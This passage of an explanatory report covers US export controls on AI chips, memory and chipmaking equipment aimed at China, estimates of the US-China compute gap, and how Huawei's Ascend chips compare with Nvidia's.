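# US chip export controls and the computing gap with China

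## What do the US controls restrict, and what are they meant to achieve?

US chip export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI), the machines that make them, and a type of memory the chips depend on. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, issued the first of these rules in October 2022 and has revised them every year since. The rules target compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. American developers have more compute than Chinese developers, and the ratio between the two amounts is the compute gap. How long the gap can last depends on how many chips China can make, buy, smuggle or rent.

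### What an AI chip does

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions or more. To produce an answer, a computer repeatedly multiplies its input by the weights and adds up the results. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an AI chip does many thousands at once. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used AI chips. Other AI chips are usually compared with its H100, launched in 2022.

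A packaged AI chip consists mainly of logic dies (pieces of processed silicon), which do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them, which hold the model's weights and feed them to the logic quickly. Fast logic is of little use with slow memory, and the Bureau of Industry and Security gave this as its reason for restricting HBM in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Suppose a model's weights fill 70 gigabytes. The chip has to read all of them once for each token (a word or word fragment) that the model writes for a user. Nvidia's H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second from its memory, so it can write at most about 48 tokens a second for that user, however fast its logic. The later H200 has equally fast logic but reads 4,800 gigabytes a second, which raises the limit to about 69.

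Large models need many chips. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so storing the weights alone takes 13 chips. Time is the bigger constraint. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak (on 16-bit numbers), so a training run of 10^26 operations would take one chip more than 3,000 years, or 100,000 chips about 12 days. Real runs take longer because no cluster works at its peak and the chips must keep exchanging partial results. The cables and switches between chips therefore matter almost as much as the chips.

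Developers train a model by passing enormous quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting its weights after each batch. This occupies a large, closely linked cluster of chips for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. One request needs only a few chips, but a popular service handles so many requests that inference can take as much compute as training, or more. Training by trial and error, now common, also involves a great deal of inference, so the two are less distinct than they used to be. A developer short of chips may be able to train a good model but lack the capacity to offer it to many users.

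BIS decides which chips to restrict mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). Its formula, printed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps (A × B + C) per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because manufacturers' datasheets count each step as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. The H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, with the doubling already included, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It runs at half that speed on 16-bit numbers, but they are twice as long, so the TPP is the same.

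To add up different chips, analysts use a simpler unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's peak processing speed divided by that of the H100. The main threshold in the US rules, a TPP of 4,800, is about 0.3 H100e. BIS's newest threshold, for data centers that rent compute to Chinese companies, is 12 million TPP, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 H100s or H200s. Both units measure only arithmetic speed, so an H200 counts the same as an H100, although its memory makes it clearly better at inference.

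### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the Commerce Control List, which describes each sensitive good by its technical properties and sets out the destinations for which an exporter needs a BIS license. BIS can grant a license, deny it, attach conditions or leave the application undecided. It announces its review policy in advance. This may be a presumption of denial, which means an applicant should expect a refusal, or case-by-case review, in which officials weigh each application on its facts.

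The thresholds for AI chips date largely from October 2023. The upper tier covers every data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance density (TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) added the density test to stop buyers from combining a larger number of small chips into something equally powerful.

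A hypothetical chip with a TPP of 4,000 on 400 square millimeters of silicon has a density of 10, which puts it in the upper tier. To get under 5.92, its designer would have to spread the same performance over more than 675 square millimeters, making each chip more expensive. The chip would still fall in a lower tier, and the 2023 rule let exporters ship chips in that tier to China only after notifying BIS and giving officials 25 days to object. Avoiding the lower tier too would take more than 2,500 square millimeters, about as much silicon as three dies of the largest size that factories can print. Chips for gaming computers and other uses outside data centers are exempt from these thresholds if their TPP is below 4,800.

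Other controls depend on who the buyer is. Exporters need a license to send controlled goods to foreign organizations on the Entity List. The list had about 3,400 names in September 2025, some 1,100 of them Chinese, according to Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a license to send advanced AI chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company's data center is in Singapore or Malaysia. BIS introduced this requirement after reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries.

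Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and most of the world's HBM comes from South Korea, but US controls can still apply to them. Under its foreign direct product rules, BIS claims authority over certain foreign-made goods if their makers used American technology, software or equipment. The goods need not contain American parts or ever enter the United States, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. Each rule covers only a particular combination of goods, destinations, buyers or uses. But American tools are so common in chip factories that BIS tells exporters to presume that any chip was made with at least one of them.

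BIS has applied the same reasoning to Chinese chips. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" US rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

The rules long covered only goods, software and technical knowledge. BIS had advised that a company selling computing capacity over the network needs no license because it ships nothing to its customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this guidance as widely cited. So a Chinese developer that could not import a chip could still rent one abroad, until BIS restricted the practice in November 2026.

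### Chips, chipmaking machines and memory

A country that cannot buy advanced chips can try to make them, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed both from the start. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) has one set of provisions for chips and supercomputers and another for chipmaking equipment.

Controls on chips work at once, because each refused shipment reduces the compute China gets that year, while controls on chipmaking machines work over years. A chip factory needs many kinds of equipment to print patterns on silicon, deposit and etch layers of material, and inspect the result, as well as spare parts and servicing. BIS restricts the machines and many of their components. It also requires American citizens, residents and companies to get a license before supporting the production of advanced chips in China, even where no American product is involved.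 For logic chips, "advanced" means roughly the 16/14-nanometer process node or smaller. A process node is a generation of manufacturing, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area.

By 2024 Chinese chipmakers were still buying machines from other countries. BIS found that these machines relied on American technology or on chips made with it, and issued two rules on foreign-made equipment. One covers a short list of the most advanced machines and applies to all of China. The other covers nearly every type of chipmaking machine on the control list, but only for factories that BIS has singled out on the Entity List. Under either rule, a single chip inside a machine can bring it under US law. BIS exempted machines shipped from certain countries that can run their own controls, including Japan and the Netherlands, which are home to the most important toolmakers outside the United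 States. How well this part of the policy works therefore depends on those countries' governments.

The same December 2024 rule also restricted HBM. Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM, and BIS wrote that it wanted to slow China's attempts to produce advanced AI chips at home. A stack needs a license if its memory bandwidth density exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, as every HBM stack then in production did. BIS chose density over plain bandwidth so that nobody could avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. The restriction applies to HBM sold separately. Once a manufacturer has packaged the memory with a processor, the thresholds for AI chips apply instead. Chinese-owned buyers face a presumption of denial, while foreign-owned companies operating in China can expect approval.

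### The rules from 2022 to 2026

- October 2022: BIS required licenses to send the most powerful AI chips, and the machines for making advanced chips, to China. It announced that it would refuse most applications.
- October 2023: BIS tightened the thresholds, partly to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the old ones. It also extended the chip controls to further countries, including some in the Middle East, and to Chinese-owned companies abroad.
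- December 2024: BIS added HBM and widened its reach over foreign-made chipmaking machines. It put 140 more organizations on the Entity List.
- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which imposed a license requirement on advanced AI chips worldwide.
- May 2025: The Trump administration announced, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce that rule.
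- January 2026: BIS moved chips of the class of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, on conditions that it set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
- November 2026: BIS required a license for advanced chips bound for any data center that rents large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on November 19, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes, and it formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

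The AI Diffusion Rule never operated as its drafters intended, but what happened to it shaped later policy. Earlier rules had covered China and a limited set of other destinations, while this one was meant to control where large clusters of AI chips could be located worldwide. It sorted countries into tiers, with eighteen close partners in the top one. Most other countries faced limits on how many chips they could receive, though special authorizations were available to data-center operators that met security conditions. Small orders, such as those from universities, needed no license. BIS also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, reasoning that someone who copies the weights obtains the model without having to train it.

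Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo presented the rule as a way to keep the technology from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partners. In a statement quoted in Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025), Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and argued that it would squander America's technological advantage and do nothing for security.

After the decision of May 2025, the rule stayed on the books for another 18 months, but BIS declined to enforce it, so companies could ship advanced chips to data centers in countries such as Singapore without a license. Data-center capacity multiplied there, and Chinese companies could rent it, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. The older license requirement for Chinese-owned companies had never lapsed, and BIS issued guidance in May 2026 to confirm this because exporters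 were unsure, as Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) explains. A Singaporean company could therefore buy the chips without a license and rent them to a Chinese company that would have needed a license to own them, even in Singapore.

### What the controls are for

BIS said its 2022 rule was meant to restrict China's access to advanced computing for "military modernization, including nuclear weapons development", intelligence work and surveillance. It said China was using such computing for military planning and logistics, radar and electronic warfare, calculations in the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and tracking its own citizens. The rule also tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, including four involved with supercomputers that US officials believed supported nuclear explosive activities.

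BIS justified restricting sales to the whole country, rather than only to the Chinese military, by citing China's policy of military-civil fusion. Under this policy, the government works to remove the barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, so an exporter can no longer reliably tell where a product will end up. This is a serious argument, but it means the same license requirement applies to a Chinese company that wants the chips for a shopping site.

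The goal of keeping a lead over China entered the rules more gradually. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its authority, supports both this goal and that of limiting military use. It directs BIS to control goods that could serve threatening military programs or repression, and it declares that national security requires American leadership in science and technology. The 2023 rule treats that leadership mostly as a limit on the controls, which BIS wrote it had tried to design without undercutting it. Yet the same rule shifted attention from particular military systems to the most capable general AI models, which BIS feared could help with weapons design, cyberattacks and battlefield decisions. Because a general model can serve any of these uses along with thousands of harmless ones, limiting military use becomes hard to separate from limiting Chinese AI development.

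By January 2026, BIS was using the US lead in computing as its standard for granting licenses. It said that allowing exports of H200-class chips would help maintain American "technological superiority", and that the license conditions were meant to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Ten months later, in its rule on rented compute, BIS returned to its older language about keeping computing power based on US technology from foreign actors who might threaten national security.

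Denying China compute and staying ahead of it are different goals, and the same facts can count as success for one and failure for the other. Suppose American developers have 10 million H100e and Chinese developers have 1 million. If both double their stock, the United States keeps its ten-to-one lead, but China has twice as much compute as before. If the United States instead licenses enough chips to raise the Chinese stock to 1.25 million, the lead narrows only to eight to one, but China has 25% more compute.

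Whether the controls should aim to limit China's total compute or preserve the US lead depends on the danger they are meant to address. Simulating a warhead or running a surveillance network takes a certain amount of compute, and a state with enough can do it even if a rival has ten times more. In a race to build the most capable model, the ratio between the two countries' compute matters more.

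## How large is the compute gap, and is it growing?

In autumn 2026, China had access to an estimated 4.6 million H100e of AI compute, and the United States contained an estimated seven times as much compute as China. The ratio falls to about five if China's total includes the chips it rents abroad, and rises to about 50 if the comparison covers only the chips each country's companies produce in a year. The gap is probably widening, though an electricity shortage in the United States could slow that.

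### Why there is no official count

Private companies own most American AI chips and measure their capacity in different ways, so the United States publishes no national total, according to The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). China publishes one, but in a unit that must be converted to compare it with other estimates. Owners of smuggled chips have good reason not to declare them. Rented compute is even harder to trace, because no one but the cloud company needs to know who the customer is. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would answer.

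Researchers have tried to get around this problem by counting the chips China has obtained or by working out how many chips its AI services must need.

### Counting the chips

Aqib Zakaria counted chips for ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in April 2026. Much of his data came from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. He converted each chip model to H100 equivalents (H100e) using its rated speed on 8-bit numbers, which is also the default in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

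Legal purchases are the most certain part of the count because Nvidia and AMD are public companies whose filings give a good idea of what they sold. Zakaria put these purchases at about 460,000 H100e. Almost half of that is the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rules. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, but each counts as only 0.15 H100e. This understates the H20's usefulness, since it has fast memory and is arguably better than an H100 at serving users (inference). Counting each H20 as a full H100 for inference would add about 1.3 million H100e to China's total.

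Chinese-made chips come to 904,000 H100e. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of these and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, for another 70,500. Most of the rest comes from Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin. Company reports give a fair idea of how many chips these firms have sold, but there is less evidence on whether the chips reach their rated speed.

Zakaria estimated smuggled chips at 452,000 H100e. He took the 2024 figure of 140,000 from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The 2025 figure of 312,000 is the median of his own simulation, which drew a random value for each uncertain input from a set range and repeated this 200,000 times. The median was 240,000 before he raised his lower bound for smuggling, after news broke of a plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

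Remote access, meaning chips that Chinese companies use in foreign data centers, is the largest and least certain item. A second simulation produced a median of 1.03 million H100e. It covers known projects, chiefly a cluster that ByteDance and Oracle share in Johor, Malaysia, and applies a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones.

The four sources add up to 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Zakaria did not subtract chips that have since burned out.

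### Working back from the workloads

In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino listed what China uses AI for and estimated how many H100s would have to run nonstop to support those uses.

Business use is the largest part of inference. OpenAI reported that about 200 organizations each used more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion, which makes at least 290 trillion tokens a year. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e per hour, serving them takes about 41,000 H100e running around the clock. Corvino scaled this up to cover the other American providers, assumed that Chinese businesses use about 40% as much as American ones, and got 50,000 H100e. Recommendation systems for apps such as Douyin and Taobao added 30,000. Surveillance, military and industrial uses added 45,000, the number Corvino is least confident in. Total inference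 came to 237,000 H100e.

Corvino then had to get from compute in use to chips owned, which took three steps:

- Chips that serve users sit idle at night and keep some capacity free for busy periods. Corvino assumed that they work 55% of the time, so 237,000 H100e running implies about 431,000 in service.
- For training, Corvino began with the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, and added half again for likely underreporting. Extending this to 20 other developers and state bodies, and to video and driving models, gave 298 million H100e-hours a year. A chip that trains for four months a year and is busy 80% of that time supplies 2,336 hours, so the work needs about 128,000 H100e.
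- The sum, about 558,000 H100e, is the fewest chips that could do all this. Corvino assumed that only 20% of China's chips are at work at any moment, while the others are in transit, awaiting installation, idle between training runs or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million.

The match looks impressive because the two results were compared only after both were finished, but the last step multiplies everything by five on the single assumption that 20% of the chips are in use. The total would be 5.6 million H100e if 10% were in use and 1.9 million if 30% were. Each percentage point changes the total by about 140,000 H100e near 20% and by about half a million near 10%.

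The assumptions also overlap, because the 55% and the 20% both allow for idle inference chips. Dividing only the compute in use (237,000 H100e for inference, plus a yearly average of about 34,000 for training) by 20% gives 1.4 million, half of Corvino's answer. The workload method makes 2.8 million look plausible, but it can't rule out half or twice as much.

### A ledger by source

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made a newer estimate in October 2026. It put the compute available to China at 4.6 million H100e and forecast 8.8 million by the end of 2027, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. Mint, which carried a Wall Street Journal article on the subject, gives two of IFP's shares for 2026: 24% from remote access and 22% from smuggling. In H100e, the two ledgers look like this:

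| Source of compute | ChinaTalk, April 2026 | IFP, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | 1.03 million (36%) | about 1.1 million (24%) |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 million (16%) | about 1.0 million (22%) |
| Chinese-made chips | 0.90 million (32%) | about 2.5 million (54%), together with legal purchases |
| Legal purchases | 0.46 million (16%) | included above |
| Total | 2.8 million | 4.6 million |

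Growth could account for most of the difference between the totals. The world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace 2.8 million H100e would become 5.1 million in six months. Coverage also matters, because Zakaria's April count does not list the Nvidia graphics cards that Chinese companies bought for AI work. Those companies bought more than a million of the cards in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. The cards are normally used for gaming and design, and they fall just under the limits in the US rules.

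*Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published by ChinaTalk in November 2026, uses a new model and estimates that remote access makes up only about a fifth of China's compute, or roughly 1.2 million H100e, which implies a total near 6 million. Data centers in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese added about 700,000 H100e between January and October, so the fall from more than a third to a fifth doesn't mean that Chinese companies were renting less. Adding that capacity to the April figure would give 1.7 million, so the new model must have started from a lower base. Because the two estimates were made by different methods, comparing them doesn't give a reliable growth rate.

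The estimates do agree that American-designed chips supply most of the compute. Foreign chips, nearly all of them American designs, supplied 68% of the compute in ChinaTalk's April count. IFP expected American designs to account for about 65% at the end of 2027, or about 5.7 million H100e.

### China's official figures

The Chinese government states the country's AI compute in exaflops (10^18 operations per second). This figure is hard to interpret without knowing the precision of the operations, meaning the bit length of the numbers they use. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official total of 788 exaflops for June 2025, measured at 16-bit precision. At the H100's 16-bit speed, this equals roughly 800,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Dividing by the H100's 8-bit speed instead would wrongly halve the estimate to 400,000.

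According to a reader's comment under ChinaTalk's count, a government speech put capacity at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. If that is also a 16-bit figure, it equals about 1.6 million H100e. It would mean that capacity doubled in six months and far exceeded the 1,037 exaflops that the market researcher IDC had forecast for that date, so officials may have widened what they count.

Still, 1.6 million is close to outside estimates that exclude rented chips. ChinaTalk's other three sources add up to 1.8 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence of nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips by the end of 2025, and equated this with a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself. That implies about 1.2 million from those two sources, and adding Epoch's median estimate for smuggling, 660,000, brings the total to 1.9 million.

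These calculations put the chips inside China at between 1.6 and 1.9 million H100e at the start of 2026. They differ on how much of that stock was smuggled, and they are not fully independent, since Zakaria used Epoch's data. The larger uncertainties are how much compute China rents and how much it has added since the start of 2026.

In April 2026, China's industry ministry published a figure for national computing power that was more than 6,000 times the combined power of the Chinese machines on the Top500 list of supercomputers, as The Star reported. Precision also explains part of this difference, because the Top500 test uses 64-bit numbers, on which an H100 is about 15 times slower than on 16-bit ones. The list includes only machines whose owners submit results. For both reasons, it is a poor guide to AI compute in either country.

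### Production, installed stock and large clusters

Epoch AI has also used customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Dan Wang gives the same ratio in *America and China*, a November 2026 Freedom Frequency essay for the Hoover Institution.

Customs records show where a chip goes but not who uses it, so a chip in Johor counts as Malaysian even if ByteDance rents all of its time. In April, ChinaTalk cited an Epoch estimate of 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) worldwide. The US share of 72% would be 14.4 million, about five times the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk attributed to China, including rentals.

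Yearly production is far more lopsided. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI compute as China, according to 80,000 Hours, which counts chips designed by American companies wherever they are manufactured. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites IFP's figures for 2026, measured in equivalents of the B300, a newer Nvidia chip. They put the United States at 6.89 million and Huawei at 62,000 to 160,000. The US figure is 43 to 111 times Huawei's, but the comparison leaves out Huawei's smaller Chinese competitors.

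The production ratio exceeds the stock ratio because Nvidia sells American chips worldwide, and China buys, smuggles and rents what it can. If the controls worked perfectly and China had to rely on its own factories, the stock ratio would gradually move toward the production ratio.

Training the most advanced models depends on how much compute a developer can gather in large clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled a dataset of such clusters and found about 75% of their total performance in the United States and 15% in China, a ratio of five to one. Tao notes that RAND, a research organization, has suggested the American advantage in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold. In ChinaTalk's November model, which counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips for this purpose, the 1.2 million H100e of rented compute make up a third of what China can use for frontier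 training, which implies a total of about 3.6 million H100e. Many companies in China have to share that total, while Anthropic alone was using roughly a third as much at the end of 2025.

The way a country divides its compute can matter as much as the total. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute and OpenAI 5 to 10%, while DeepSeek has barely 1%. It argues that China could catch up or take the lead if it were better than the United States at concentrating its chips in one project.

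IFP's estimate of a 16-fold American advantage refers to compute for training. 80,000 Hours presents it as the ratio of all AI computing power, which is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. Sixteen times 4.6 million H100e would give the United States 74 million, but the whole world would have only 66 million even if its 20 million had grown 3.3-fold during 2026.

### Which side is growing faster

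IFP's forecast implies that China's compute will grow about 1.9-fold by the end of 2027. If American compute grew at the worldwide rate of 3.3-fold a year, a lead of seven to one would widen to about twelve to one over the same period. IFP made its forecast before the November 2026 rule on rented compute. It expected remote access to rise from 1 million to 2.8 million H100e, an increase that accounts for more than 40% of the forecast growth. Without that increase, China would reach about 7 million H100e instead of 8.8 million.

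The AI Futures Project expects the American lead in compute to stay at about five to one. It notes that Chinese companies spent around a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. If each side buys chips roughly in proportion to what it already has, the ratio hardly changes.

More recent spending figures fit this view. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle) would invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, against $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. That is 7.5 to one, close to the ratio of installed compute. The growth rates are also close, about 76% a year for the American companies and above 80% for the Chinese ones.

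However, a dollar buys less compute for Chinese companies than for American ones. American companies can order Nvidia's newest chips, while Chinese companies must use weaker chips, smuggle in better ones or rent access to them. Domestic production is unlikely to make up the difference soon, since the Council on Foreign Relations expects Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's to fall from 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027. The ratio of American to Chinese compute will therefore probably grow even if the ratio of spending does not.

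Money is not the tightest constraint on the largest Chinese companies either. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Southeast Asia, enough to roughly double China's rented pool, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them. The state-owned Bank of China has also pledged 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for new AI computing centers, according to City Journal's *Trump’s Misguided Chips Deal With China*. Even so, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

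Smaller Chinese developers are short of money as well as chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Heffernan puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, although Chinese government funds make up some of the difference.

### Electricity

China has a clear advantage in electricity. It added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, according to City Journal, and in 2025 it added more than eight times as much as the United States, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Much of this is solar and wind, which on average produce well below their rated capacity, but China is still building far faster than the United States.

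Heffernan cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centers will be about 49 gigawatts short of the power they need by 2028. That shortfall is almost as large as the 56 gigawatts of data-center capacity that, according to ChinaTalk, the United States should have by the end of 2026.

A shortage of chips, rather than power, seems to limit China's compute for now, so more power stations won't add compute until China has more chips. Heffernan, who writes for investors, concludes that energy will settle the contest, but also estimates that by the end of 2026, all the Huawei chips made since 2025 could use no more than about a tenth of China's data-center capacity. Plentiful power does make weak chips more useful, because Huawei can link more of them into one system and accept a higher electricity bill.

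The shortage could hold US growth below the 3.3-fold trend, in which case the ratio would widen more slowly than the chip numbers imply. American companies can avoid part of the shortage by using data centers abroad. Since the November rule, some Southeast Asian operators that built data centers for Chinese clients have been seeking American customers, and Mint reports that they may have to cut prices to win them.

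## How far behind are Chinese AI chips and the systems built from them?

Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations a second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and about a seventh as many as the B300 from 2025. Its memory is more competitive, so the gap is smaller for running models for users than for training them. Huawei wires thousands of chips together to make up for each chip's weaker performance. Chinese developers have begun to train large models on domestic chips, but these models don't yet match the best American ones.

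### One chip against another

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that Chinese companies produce. Huawei's Ascend 950 has two versions with the same logic but different memory. The 950PR came out in early 2026, and Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the last quarter of the year. The table uses Epoch AI's September 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia. The plans for the 960DT come from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* by Eric Xu (2025), Huawei's rotating chairman, and from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). A petaflop is 10^15 operations a second.

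| Chip | Available from | Peak speed on 4-bit numbers | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | none (2 petaflops on 8-bit numbers) | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 13.5 petaflops | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | late 2026 | about 35 petaflops | 22 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 2 petaflops (1 on 8-bit numbers) | 1.6 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 2 petaflops (1 on 8-bit numbers) | 4 TB/s |
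| Huawei Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 4 petaflops (2 on 8-bit numbers) | 9.6 TB/s |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in 4-bit speed to grow from 6.75-fold to about 17.5-fold in 2027, based on a comparison of Rubin with Huawei's Ascend 950. But Epoch used Huawei's old schedule, in which the Ascend 960 arrives at the end of 2027. In September 2026, Huawei moved the 960DT up to the first quarter of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Rubin's lead over that chip would be about ninefold. Lupa.cz's *Opačný efekt sankcí, Čína vytvořila vlastní AI čipy a podíl Nvidie klesá* gives the 960 up to 8 petaflops, which would halve the gap again, but Huawei's roadmap lists 4.

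The 960DT's memory should also be faster than the B300's, but less than half as fast as Rubin's. The chip may not be available in large quantities at launch, however. When Huawei announced the new schedule, it was still testing the large systems built from the 950DT.

Huawei's 950DT has become a worse value compared with the B300. Epoch AI assumed prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the B300 offered 3.4 times as much 4-bit computing per dollar, while both chips offered 0.2 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei has since raised its price to more than 250,000 yuan because of a memory shortage, according to Mint's *Chinas AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. That is about $37,300, by the conversion in the German article *Huawei-Aktie*. At that price, the 950DT provides about half as much bandwidth per dollar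 as the B300 and a sixth as much computing. Chinese companies can't legally buy a B300 at its American price, so many will pay Huawei's.

### Why the gap depends on the work

A chip answers a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. It can use each weight for thousands of tokens every time it fetches that weight from memory, so arithmetic speed is the limit. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time and rereads the weights for each token, so it can go only as fast as it reads memory. For a model with 70 gigabytes of weights, memory speed limits one user to about 48 tokens a second on an H100, 23 on a 950PR, 57 on a 950DT and 114 on a B300.

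Huawei designed the two versions of the 950 around this difference. The 950PR, for prefill, uses cheaper and slower memory, which Epoch AI thinks is closer to phone memory than to true HBM. Huawei keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which it sells for decode and training.

Training takes even more arithmetic than prefill, and the chips must keep exchanging results, so one slow or broken chip can delay thousands of others. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Ryan Cunningham (2026) modeled the 950DT against Nvidia's GB300, which combines the B300 with an Nvidia processor. The GB300 has about twice the memory capacity and bandwidth, and delivers about three times as much inference but eight to ten times as much training. The two use about the same amount of energy per token.

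DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in 2026 that about 16,000 Huawei chips were equivalent to 4,000 of Nvidia's, according to a leaked transcript. By Cunningham's estimates, that four-to-one ratio is reasonable for inference but greatly overstates the performance of Huawei's chips in training. These estimates come from a model rather than a side-by-side test.

### Three ways to get more from a chip

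A designer can make a chip faster by packing its transistors more densely, making each die larger or putting more dies in the package. These gains multiply, so doubling the density, making each die 50% larger and doubling the number of dies would give six times as many transistors.

The export controls mainly limit how densely Chinese chipmakers can pack transistors onto a chip. Printing the smallest features requires advanced lithography machines, which China cannot import. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures Huawei's chips, instead uses older machines to print fine patterns in several passes, which is slower and costs more. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, while the process that Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin fits about 224 million. Both companies are improving, and Epoch expects the ratio to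 stay near two until 2030.

China is free to make larger dies, but on SMIC's process they are expensive. Defects land at random on the silicon wafer, and a single one can ruin a die. If D is the number of defects per square millimeter and A is the die's area, the share of working dies (the yield) is roughly:

Yield = e^(−D × A)

In Epoch's example, a phone chip of 137 square millimeters has a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, a die of 800 square millimeters would have a yield of only 12%. The formula gives 18% for a die of about 665 square millimeters, the size used in Huawei's older Ascend 910C, and 35% for one of about 400, the size used in the 950. The smaller size would give Huawei more than three times as many working dies per wafer.

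TSMC reportedly made many of the dies in Huawei's 910C. Epoch thinks Huawei used smaller dies in the 950 because it now depends more on SMIC. The 950 is weaker as a result, at about 0.5 H100 equivalents compared with about 0.76 for the 910C, although the 910C lacks the 950's fast 8-bit mode.

The easiest way for China to raise chip performance is to put more dies in each package, since it has a large and experienced packaging industry. Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. SMIC's next process should raise density by only about 20%, so most of the remaining 3.3-fold gain has to come from more or larger dies. Each added die raises the chance that the package fails, which wastes everything in it.

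TSMC is also enlarging its packages, from 5.5 times the area of the largest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028, so Huawei has to fit more silicon into each package just to keep up. Epoch expects the Ascend 970 to be the first Ascend chip that comes close to Nvidia's B200, which came out four years earlier.

### Stacking logic

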